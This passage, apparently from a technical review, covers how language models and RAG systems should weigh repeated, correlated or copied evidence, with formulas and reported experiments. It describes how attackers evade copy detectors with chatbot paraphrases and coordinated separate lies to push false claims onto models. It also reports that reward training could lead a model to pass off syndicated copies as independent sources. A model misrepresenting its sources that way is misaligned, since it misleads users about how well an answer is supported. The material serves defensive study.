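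The theorem concerns the worst case. A system that knew that half of all such pairs were copies could answer 0.753, which would be right on average but wrong for every individual pair. However, it would need a reliable estimate of how common copying is, and an attacker who plants copies makes any such estimate outdated.

Real texts also contain clues to a shared origin, such as the same quotation or the same odd mistake. Bara tested a simple method on 200 invented cases, using software to group four reports in each case by how similar their written explanations were. Changing the writing style changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one evidence root to four changed it by only 0.040. At every similarity threshold, the software either grouped too many reports with separate roots or separated too many that shared one.

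The test made that failure almost inevitable, because its wording came from fixed templates that contained nothing from the original document. The experiment shows that similarity can mislead, but not how often this happens on the web. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports a related problem with news, where independent reports of an event scored nearly as high on embedding similarity to the original report as rewrites of that report did.

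### The effective number of reports

If a reader does know that reports share a root, the remaining task is to work out what the extra ones are worth. Bara derives an exact answer for numerical reports. The root equals the true value plus an error with variance σ², and each report equals the root plus a separate reading error with variance ν². (Variance is the average squared error, provided that the errors average out to zero.)

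Averaging m reports makes the reading errors partly cancel, but the root's error is the same in every report and stays. The average therefore has an error variance of σ² + ν²/m, while a single report has σ² + ν². Averaging independent reports divides the variance by their number, so the m related reports are worth

m_eff = (σ² + ν²) / (σ² + ν²/m) = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent ones. The correlation ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²) is the share of a single report's error variance that comes from the root. If ρ = 0, m reports are worth m. If ρ = 1, they are worth one. For values in between, no number of reports can be worth more than 1/ρ.

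If a third of the error variance comes from the shared origin, three reports are worth 3/(1 + 2/3) = 1.8 independent ones, ten are worth 2.5, and no number of reports is worth more than three. Survey statisticians were using the formula by the 1960s, and Clemen and Winkler published a version for dependent information sources in 1985.

### Counting a shared origin once

Counting each origin once is right when the reports are exact copies, but it loses information whenever each report contributes something of its own.

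*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates each rule's error on yes-or-no questions. Two sources each supply three reports, and each report has a 65 percent chance of being right. The correlation measures how strongly one report's correctness predicts that of another from the same source. The last three columns give each rule's error as the average squared distance from the exact Bayesian probability.

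| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Count all six reports | Count each source's majority once | Count each source's earliest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.0188 | 0.0447 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.0092 | 0.0052 | 0.0235 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.0209 | 0.0012 | 0.0117 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Three measurements from one laboratory could have unrelated errors, which means a correlation of zero, and each would then deserve full weight despite the shared origin. At a correlation of 0.3, keeping only the earliest report from each source is still worse than ignoring the shared origin. Taking the majority within each source works much better, partly because when three reports from one source split two to one, together they are worth exactly one report for the side with two.

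Bara's formula for numerical reports gives 1.875 and 1.364 at the two middle correlations, slightly more than the exact values for yes-or-no answers. The formula is a good approximation here, but the right discount depends on the kind of report.

Counting reports that share an origin as a single report can also make a hijack easier. If three honest reports with a correlation of 0.3 face one false report of the same apparent accuracy, the honest answer should have a probability of about 0.61. Counting the three as one lowers that to 0.5, which makes the false answer equally likely.

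Partly related reports are common in medical research, since a single clinical trial often yields a main paper and later analyses of subgroups, safety or long-term effects. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link reports of the same study and keep the useful information from each.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models distinguish an independent trial from another report on the same trial. For example, after reading the main paper on STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, a model might receive either a later analysis of STRIVE or a paper on ARISE, a separate trial of the same drug. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts on each of three medical topics. When separate prompts asked it to combine the evidence, it marked the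 later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts per topic. Three topics are few, but the result suggests that a model can recognise that two papers report on the same trial and still count them as independent evidence.

### When readers share errors

So far, each reader has made separate mistakes. Several copies of one language model may instead misread a document in the same way. If γ is the correlation between two readers' errors, then a portion γν² of the reading error never cancels. The correlation between reports rises to

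ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

and the variance of the average can't fall below σ² + γν², however many readers there are. In terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance, the ceiling drops from 1/σ² to 1/(σ² + γν²).

Bara measured these quantities in experiments with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies and had to work out the total from three figures, one of which the memo gave only as a percentage of another. The total in each memo differed somewhat from the company's true revenue, so the memo had an error of its own. On 100 companies that Bara set aside for calibration, σ² was 2,518.7, ν² was 5,107.8 and γ was 0.719. These values imply the following effective numbers:

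| Readings of one memo | Worth if reading errors are independent | Worth with the measured error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Bara then tested software that treats every reading as independent. For each of 300 other companies, the software combined the readings into a 95 percent interval, which should contain the true revenue 95 times in 100. The interval contained the true revenue 94.0 percent of the time with one reading, but only 26.3 percent of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. The extra readings narrowed the interval without making its center much more accurate.

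Software that accounted for the shared memo, but not for shared reading errors, had coverage between 85.0 and 94.0 percent. Including the correlation of 0.719 raised coverage to between 94.0 and 95.3 percent. Bara tested this second correction after the first fell short, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. But the correction used only values from the calibration companies, so Bara did not tune it to the results it corrected.

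In another test, the number of readings stayed at 16 while the number of separate memos rose from one to 16. When the readings were treated as independent, coverage rose from 40.0 to 92.7 percent, and with 16 memos it matched the coverage of software that tracked the roots. The overconfidence therefore came from the shared root, not from the number of reports.

The 92.7 percent figure also suggests that the model's errors on different memos were nearly independent. That is encouraging for systems such as RobustRAG, in which one model reads every passage. But these errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes about companies the model had no prior knowledge of. A model that learned a misconception in training may misread many separate documents in the same direction.

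### A jury with one body of evidence

Sources can share an origin without copying each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, study a jury whose members all hear the same testimony and each decide separately what it shows. Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent given the truth, but these votes are independent only given the evidence. If the defendant is guilty and ten jurors have voted for acquittal, the evidence is probably misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote for acquittal too.

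Dietrich and List define misleading evidence as evidence that would lead even an ideal interpreter to the wrong verdict. They assume each juror is more likely than not to reach the ideal interpreter's verdict. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match that verdict, so the majority's probability of being right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

Suppose the evidence points to the correct verdict in 90 percent of cases, and each juror interprets it correctly 70 percent of the time. A single juror is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The majority verdict of a large jury would almost always be right if jurors with that accuracy were independent, but when they share this evidence, its accuracy can approach only 90 percent. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous guilty verdict from a very large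 jury leaves a 10 percent chance of innocence. Ten million unanimous jurors would therefore not meet a 95 percent threshold for conviction, as Dietrich and List point out for cases of this kind.

A dissenter with new evidence can outweigh such a jury. The unanimous verdict favors guilt by 9 to 1. If an independent test that is right 95 percent of the time indicates innocence, that result alone favors innocence by 19 to 1. Together, the verdict and the test favor innocence by 19 to 9, a probability of about 0.68. Another juror who merely read the same testimony differently would hardly change the odds.

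Ulcer specialists in the 1970s were like a jury whose members had all seen the same evidence, so another specialist's opinion would have added little. Marshall and Warren's biopsies provided evidence from a new source.

### Language models as related sources

Different language models may also count as related sources, because they learn from overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the wrong options. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 percent.

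Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for both factors. A developer who replaces weak models with strong ones may therefore gain accuracy but lose some of the independence that makes voting useful.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven companies that judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent models of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent. Kohli took the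 majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so correlations among current models may differ, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect lower ones.

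Web pages written by different models may repeat the same error even if none copied another, so a search for copied text would not reveal the problem.

### What provenance records cannot establish

A provenance record lists the documents, data and earlier reports that went into a new report. If the record is complete and accurate, it can show that a passage derives only from material the reader already has, but it cannot show that two reports with different sources are independent. Two surveys may sample the same unrepresentative group, and the same interference may affect two instruments. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The models may well have a common origin that no public record mentions.

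A record that two reports share a root also doesn't show how strongly they are correlated. They could be exact copies or nearly independent measurements, so the reader still needs an estimate of ρ. Without one, Bara suggests cautious methods such as covariance intersection, which combines numerical estimates without overstating their precision, whatever their correlation. This method loses some real information when the estimates are in fact independent.

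A record of where reports came from does not establish that the original claim is true. Tracing every copy of Germain's hot-dog ranking would correctly lead to his website, but he invented the contest. An attacker can also invent several origins, for example by publishing five fake surveys under five names, and an accurate record would list five separate origins.

If independent reports are given more weight, anyone who wants influence has a motive to hide what they copied. Honest sources may also have reasons for secrecy. A journalist with two separate informants, for example, may have to keep both anonymous. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs might one day let the journalist show that the informants are different people without identifying them, but leaves open how to design a system in which nobody gains by lying about where a report came from.

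## Detecting copies and telling the model about them

Publishers rarely state which earlier report an article came from, and Bara proved that software cannot always infer it from the text. But much copying is easy to spot. A system that finds copies can remove them before the model reads the evidence, so nine reprints against a single dissenting report become one report against one. Or it can leave the copies in and tell the model that they share a source.

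### Shared errors

*Integrating conflicting data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) studies databases that collect the same facts from many sources, some of which copy from others. It detects copying mainly by looking for shared errors. A factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two accurate sources that don't copy will often agree on the right answer but rarely make the same mistake.

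Suppose two sources are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources work independently, both give the right answer with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2²/10 = 0.004. If one copies everything from the other, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A shared right answer multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 0.8/0.64 = 1.25, while a shared mistake multiplies them by 0.2/0.004 = 50, about as much as 17 or 18 shared right answers.

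Using this clue requires identifying which answers are mistakes, but that depends on how much each source's vote should count. The algorithm therefore alternates between estimating which sources copy from which and estimating which answers are true. Popular misconceptions weaken the clue. If two mistaken sources choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, as pairs of language models did in one of Kim and colleagues' sets, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only about 8. The method also needs many answers from each source, but a web page retrieved for one question may supply only one.

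### Shared wording

Software can also look for copied text. For *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, researchers took a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 6,877 news outlets, published between 2017 and 2019. They searched for near-copies with a standard technique called MinHash, which works as follows:

1. The program takes the first 2,000 characters of each article and lists every run of five consecutive words, called a shingle.
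2. The similarity of two articles is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together. If each has 300 shingles and they share 240, the similarity is 240/360, or about 0.67.
3. Since 200,000 articles form about 20 billion pairs, the program estimates similarity with a shortcut. A hash function gives each shingle a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each article. The smallest number overall is equally likely to belong to any of the 360 shingles, so the two articles have the same smallest number with probability 240/360. The program repeats this with 64 hash functions, and the share of matches estimates the similarity.
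4. The program sorts articles into buckets according to parts of these lists of 64 numbers, and compares only articles that fall into the same bucket.
5. It links articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity is at least 0.6, then joins the linked pairs into chains.

The detector linked 18.9 percent of the articles to a near-copy in another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample contained only about 28 percent of the full collection and many articles' near-copies were missing from it. Most chains of linked articles contained two outlets, but 165 contained more than ten.

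The researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52, both outlets carried the same news agency story, and in 40, the outlets had the same owner. Another 22 pairs shared other licensed content, eight reproduced a press release, and in one, an outlet had republished another's article. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages. When the software ignored lines that appeared in at least 20 articles, the share of genuine links rose from 82 to 97 percent.

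To measure how many copies the detector misses, the researchers edited 200 articles as a client newspaper might edit agency copy, removing the agency's credit and the first line and cutting the last 30 percent. The detector linked 92 percent of these reprints to their originals. But when three language models paraphrased the same 200 articles, it linked none of the paraphrases. An attacker with access to a chatbot can therefore defeat this method with little effort.

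### Names and figures

A rewrite changes the wording of an article but usually keeps its names, dates and figures, while a reporter who covers the same event separately will usually find some new ones. The researchers turned this difference into a test of entity novelty:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

The items are names, dates, figures and quotations. If the later report contains ten items and eight of them appear in the earlier report, its novelty is 0.2. The test flags a report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

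The test flagged 91 percent of the rewrites by phi4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and 81 and 90 percent of those by two other models. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event. When the researchers told phi4 to add invented names and details, the test still flagged about 70 percent of its rewrites.

The test did much worse on ordinary journalism, flagging only 17 percent of 63 pairs of articles that came from the same source, such as a press release that both newspapers had rewritten. Journalists who rewrite a release tend to add names and figures. Those additions may be valuable, but the central claim still comes from one source.

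Entity novelty also does not measure what a report claims. "The minister confirmed the plan" and "the minister denied the plan" contain the same names, so the test could flag a correction as a copy of the story it corrects. A system that keeps only the earliest report would then delete the correction. One precaution is to compare reports only with others that give the same answer. The researchers did not test for this problem, because all the reports of a claim in their experiments agreed.

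### A note about the source

The simplest way to handle copies, once a system has found them, is to tell the model about them. The researchers showed four language models false claims about invented people, each supported by one or more news reports, and asked whether the claim was true. When a claim had three identical reprints, each came from a different outlet. In some trials, the researchers added a note that all the reports were reprints of one agency story, and in others they added a table listing the same original source for each report. The table below shows the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

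| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with note | Three reprints with table of origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6 | 71 | 74 | 42 |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21 | 90 | 82 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 1 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were their only evidence. The figures therefore measure how persuasive the reports were, not how well the models detect lies.

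The note barely affected the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model from 2025, followed it but overreacted. This model accepted 64 percent of claims backed by one report, and three reprints should count the same as one report. With the note, it accepted no claims, not even the true ones. It seems to have taken the note as a warning that the story was false. When the researchers also allowed the answer "Unsure", the model more sensibly chose it for every claim that came with the note.

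A mistaken note can suppress good evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that had three differently worded reports, but only 36 percent of them when a note labeled the reports as rewrites of one story. If a system accepted such notes from the passages themselves, an attacker could discredit several honest reports by claiming that they were copies. The notes should therefore come only from the system's own detector, though its false matches can also do harm.

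### Removing the copies

The other option is to show the model only the earliest report from each chain. In a simulated news stream, this lowered the four models' acceptance rates by 10 to 24 percentage points for copied lies and by at most 4.2 points for true claims.

The researchers then ran their detectors on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Each copied lie appeared in an original article and ten copies. The coordinated lies appeared in two articles that did not copy each other. The table shows the percentage of claims that the two smaller models accepted.

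| Model and evidence shown | True claims | Lies in reprints | Lies in rewrites | Lies in rewrites with invented details | Coordinated lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| phi4, one per chain | 49 | 9 | 14 | 34 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 30 |

Removing the copies worked much better than the note had for these two models. The result for reprints is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had originally found those chains with the same text detector. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had increased its acceptance of those claims too, while phi4's fell by only 2.4.

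A system could also skip the model's judgment and accept only claims that appear in at least two chains. This rule rejects every true claim that only one source has reported. An attacker can also fool it by publishing many copies of a lie. If the detector finds each of ten copies with probability 0.92, it misses at least one with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57. A missed copy counts as a second chain, so the system accepts the lie. Publishing more copies makes a miss more likely.

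That calculation assumes the detector's misses are independent. In a test with 20 groups of ten rewrites, the entity-novelty test missed 6 percent of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, about 46 percent of the groups would have had at least one miss, but only 15 percent did. Some original articles were harder to match than others. This clustering helped the defense here, but an attacker could look for the kind of article that evades the detector and use it every time.

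### What to keep from each group

Keeping only one report from each chain can discard useful details that appear only in the others. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, propose removing exact repetition within each group and joining the remaining passages into a single record. The model then receives all the different content, but each group appears only once.

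They tested four models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, to see whether the boundaries between records affect a model's answer when the words stay the same. In one experiment, they presented four 40-word passages from a single document as either one record or four. Splitting the record raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. In another, the four passages came from separate sources, and merging them into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points.

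These are large effects for a change in how the same content is presented. RAG systems often cut long documents into pieces before searching them, so a long document may gain influence merely because it supplies more pieces. Wrongly merging independent sources is just as harmful, because it discards genuine corroboration.

The extra content also raised the probability of the record's answer, which was 3 to 30 points higher when a single record contained all four passages from one document than when it contained only one of them. Liu and colleagues also note that the right grouping depends on the claim. Two articles may take their casualty figure from the same agency but rely on different witnesses for the cause of the accident. They belong in one group for the casualty figure and in separate groups for the cause.

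A system that must keep only one version of a piece of evidence should usually keep the original. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) found that when agents sent one another their own restatements of evidence instead of the original sentences, accuracy fell by 35 to 51 percentage points. Between 59 and 73 percent of these restatements came from agents that supported a wrong answer at the time, and some added a conclusion or reversed a danger that the original described. Neutral paraphrases by a language model lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, so the damage came from the restatements' slant rather than their rewording.

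### Telling a model to count each source once

Small models may ignore information about sources. Newer models can follow precise instructions, but this creates a different risk when the reports from one source are not exact copies. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of prompting language models to count each source once.

They needed problems with a known correct probability, so they generated artificial worlds. Each world has a hidden yes-or-no fact, and the prompt states that the chance of "yes" is 25, 50 or 75 percent. Two sources each form a view of the fact, which is right with probability a. Each source then issues three reports, and each report independently reverses the source's view with probability e. The probability that a single report is right is therefore

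r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The researchers chose a and e so that r was always 0.65, while the correlation between reports from the same source varied:

| Correlation within a source | Probability that the source is right (a) | Probability that a report reverses the source's view (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0, the source is always right and errors arise separately in each report, so the six reports are independent. At 1, the three reports from a source are exact repetitions. In between, finding the correct probability takes the same kind of calculation as for the three newspapers that garble an agency's story, and the models had all the numbers they needed in the prompt.

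Without any instruction about counting, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 worlds. When the researchers then told them to use only the earliest report from each source, both models did so in every world. When the reports were independent, following this instruction raised their average squared error from almost zero to 0.044, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points.

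Suppose the prior odds are even and all six reports say yes. If the reports are independent, the odds of yes are (0.65/0.35)⁶, or about 41 to 1, which is a probability of 0.976. A model that counts only one report from each source gets (0.65/0.35)², or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 0.775. If each source's reports are exact repetitions, 0.775 is correct and the instruction causes no error.

The instruction had a different effect on two smaller models. The table shows the resulting change in each model's error, so positive numbers mean worse answers.

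| Correlation within a source | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.044 | +0.030 | −0.014 |
| 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.007 | no clear change |
| 0.6 | +0.012 | −0.010 | no clear change |
| 1 | 0 | −0.030 | no clear change |

Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of correlation. When the three reports were exact repetitions, it treated them as worth about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction corrected this, so it helped when the correlation was high. Luna often repeated the prior probability from the prompt and gave the reports too little weight. The instruction reduced its error when the reports were independent, although Luna rarely followed the rule correctly. Checking only whether the models obeyed the instruction would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

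A gentler note said that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note was safer, never raising any of the four models' errors by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did when the reports were exact repetitions.

These results probably overstate how well the strongest models would weigh real web pages, which don't come with values for a and e. In a follow-up, the researchers described the correlation in words without giving the exact parameters. Opus then came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 319 of 998 worlds, and Sol did so in 435. Many of the other answers may still have been close.

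Shao and colleagues also cite *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which statements about where reports came from slightly weakened the effect of distinct documents. The effect fell by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, the logarithmic scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up, so the odds changed by a factor of at most 1.13. This reduction is small compared with the harm from the strict instruction.

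### Recognizing a shared source and using it

A model may know that two reports share a source and still count both, as GPT-5.5 did with medical papers on the same trial. Krishna and colleagues tried to fix this by adding identifiers for each study and telling the model to combine reports by trial, while leaving all the reports in the prompt. On two further medical topics, GPT-5.5 wrongly treated a second paper from the same trial as independent support in four of five attempts without the instruction and in none with it. With the instruction, it still counted a separate trial as independent support. Results for four smaller open models were mixed.

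This instruction is less drastic than telling a model to ignore all but one report. Like the Cochrane Handbook's advice to reviewers, it links the reports but lets the model use what each one adds.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured how strongly models react to shared origins when the prompt describes them plainly. In their 500 invented scenarios, observers make records and messengers pass them on. The researchers separately varied the number of messages, messengers and original records, and measured how often a model changed its answer. For Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, repeating a message shifted answers toward the message's claim by 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second messenger with the same record shifted them by 5.7 points. Replacing the shared record with a separate one shifted them by 58.7 points.

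This is close to how a careful reader would behave, and very different from the strong response to repetition that Schuster and colleagues found in their tables about fictional people. Stating the path of each record in the prompt may explain the difference, though the models and tasks also differed. But the behavior is inconsistent. The same change to a separate record moved GPT-6 Sol's answers by 42.3 points in one arrangement of the evidence, but a similar test of independence in another arrangement moved them by only 0.7.

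Presentation also affected the result. The researchers restated the relevant facts in prose and then in a ledger organized by source. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, the ledger increased the effect of a separate record by 9.4 and 10.6 points compared with prose. In a 9-billion-parameter model, a rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect from 36.2 to 58.2 points. These conflicts had no correct answer, so a larger effect shows that a model's answers depended more on where the information came from, not that they became more accurate.

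### Rewarding independent support

Developers can train a model to look for independent sources instead of giving it instructions with each question. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, first examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed an automatic check for correctness, but 33.2 percent cited several web addresses that led back to the same underlying evidence. A reader who counted citations would have thought these answers better supported than they were.

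The researchers built a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. It asks a series of questions and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources have at least two independent roots?
4. Does the answer notice any disagreement among the sources?
5. Does it describe a consensus accurately, or attribute each side of a disagreement to its sources?
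6. If the sources disagree, does it weigh their authority, dates and internal consistency?

An answer's score is the number of the question it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 83.9 percent of 1,160 test cases correctly. The researchers then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write answers from a fixed set of documents. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the results. The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers scoring 5 or more rose from 19.1 to 40.2 percent.

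The reward measures how an answer uses its sources, not whether it is true, so the higher scores don't show that the model became more accurate. Zhao and colleagues also point out that training could reward dishonesty. If all the supporting documents have one root, no honest answer can score above 3, but a model that learns to present syndicated copies as independent might wrongly get a higher score. The model in this experiment couldn't search for another source, which would have been the honest way to improve. An answer that relies on a lone dissenter also fails the third question, even if it is correct, because it has only one root.

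### Sources that coordinate without copying

All the text-based methods above detect traces that one report leaves in another. Two people can agree on a lie in private and then write separate articles, each with its own wording, witnesses and figures. These methods would find no copied text, because the articles derive from the private agreement rather than from each other, and neither article mentions that agreement.

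The experiment with real articles included such pairs, and the detectors merged only 1 percent of them. Showing one report per chain therefore barely reduced the share of coordinated lies that phi4 accepted, from 62 percent to 61 percent. The rule that requires two chains accepted 99 percent. With all reports visible, two coordinated articles persuaded phi4 about as often as an original and ten copies did, so an attacker loses little by writing two separate pages instead of mass copying one.

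A stricter detector would not solve the problem, because two honest reporters at the same event also write articles with the same central claim and different details. If the detector merged every such pair, it would discard the independent confirmation it is supposed to protect.

Agents can also share a mistake without lying or copying one another's conclusions. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of evidence that led them toward a rumor. The group accepted the rumor more than half the time, whether it decided by majority vote or had a judge with access to the original material review the case. The agents' explanations could differ and still depend on the same unverified connection between facts. The researchers suggest recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added,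 so that later agents can see when several explanations rest on one assumption.

Detecting deliberate coordination requires information from outside the articles. Ownership records may show that one company owns two outlets, and publication times may reveal a campaign. Two outlets that repeatedly publish the same false claims are also suspicious, even if they never share a sentence. But someone has to establish that the earlier claims were false, and this check can't catch a website created for a single lie, because it has no earlier claims.

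## Weighting sources by their track record

The accuracy of a source's earlier claims is evidence about its next one. If one website has usually been right, and the sites that contradict it have been right only slightly more often than chance, a system may be right to believe that website over all the others. An attacker's new page has no such history, so using track records could let a system trust some lone dissenters without trusting all of them. However, it is difficult to find out how often each source has been right.

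### The best weight for a source

The odds rule assumed that every source is equally accurate. When accuracies differ, each report still multiplies the odds of its answer by p/(1−p), but p is now that source's own accuracy. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each source gets a weight of

w = log[p/(1−p)]

and the log-odds of answer A are

log prior odds + total weight of the sources for A − total weight of the sources for B

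If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the answer with the larger total weight is more probable. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) presents a theorem that no other rule is right more often when voters are independent and their accuracies are known. In its example, five people have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best individual is right 90 percent of the time, a simple majority 87.7 percent, and the weighted vote 92.7 percent. The two most accurate members decide the weighted vote when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

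With natural logarithms, a source with an accuracy of 0.95 has a weight of ln 19, or 2.94, and a source with an accuracy of 0.60 has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.405. Seven of the weaker sources have a combined weight of 2.84 and eight have 3.24, so the strong source outweighs seven of them but not eight. The probability that the strong source is right is about 0.85 against three opponents, 0.53 against seven, and 0.43 against eight.

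| Accuracy of the lone source | Weight | Opponents with accuracy 0.60 that it outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 11 |

The weight rises steeply as accuracy approaches 1, where accuracy is hardest to measure. A source with an accuracy of 0.90 has a 12 percent chance of getting 20 questions in a row right, and a system that then rated it at 0.99 would give it more than twice its correct weight. The weight is negative when accuracy is below 0.5, so support from a source that is usually wrong counts against an answer.

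On questions with more than two possible answers, agreement is stronger evidence, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. With four options and equally likely errors, a source's weight becomes log[3p/(1−p)]. The source with an accuracy of 0.95 then outweighs two agreeing 0.60 sources, but not three.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Usually nobody has a list of correct answers against which to score the sources. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in medical records, where they wanted to know how often observers made mistakes about a patient whose true condition was unavailable. Their method can begin with a majority vote as a provisional set of answers and then alternates between two steps:

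1. Estimate each observer's error rates by comparing that observer's reports with the provisional answers.
2. Estimate the answers again, using those error rates to decide how much each report counts.

The loop stops when the estimates settle. The method works because accurate observers agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, provided their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, two observers who are each 90 percent accurate agree 82 percent of the time, while two who are each 60 percent accurate agree 52 percent of the time.

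Yin, Han and Yu built TruthFinder, a similar loop for websites, in 2008. It rates a website as more trustworthy if the facts on it seem likely to be true, and rates a fact as more likely to be true if it appears on trustworthy websites. Computer scientists call this family of methods truth discovery.

### RA-RAG

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, brought the loop to RAG with a system called RA-RAG. It keeps each source's documents in a separate collection, where a source might be a news website or a single social media account. Before anyone uses the system, it estimates reliability as follows:

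1. It turns claims in the documents into questions. A document that blames 5G networks for COVID-19 yields the question "What causes COVID-19?"
2. A language model answers each question separately from each source's documents. A second model checks the answers and replaces any that the documents don't support with "I don't know". The software then groups answers that have the same meaning.
3. Every source starts with a weight of 1, so the first estimate of each answer is a majority vote.
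4. A source's reliability score, ŵ, is the share of its answers that match the estimated ones. "I don't know" doesn't count for or against it.
5. The system converts the score into a weight, v = Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources, and returns to the vote with the new weights.

A source gets a weight of zero if it matches no more often than a random guess among N answers, where N is the largest possible number of different answers. The weight rises linearly with the match rate and, unlike the logarithmic weight, stays finite even for a source that matches every time.

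For each question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable, skips those with nothing relevant, and stops once four have answered. A weighted vote among the four determines the final answer. With 1,000 sources, this takes about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy falls only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

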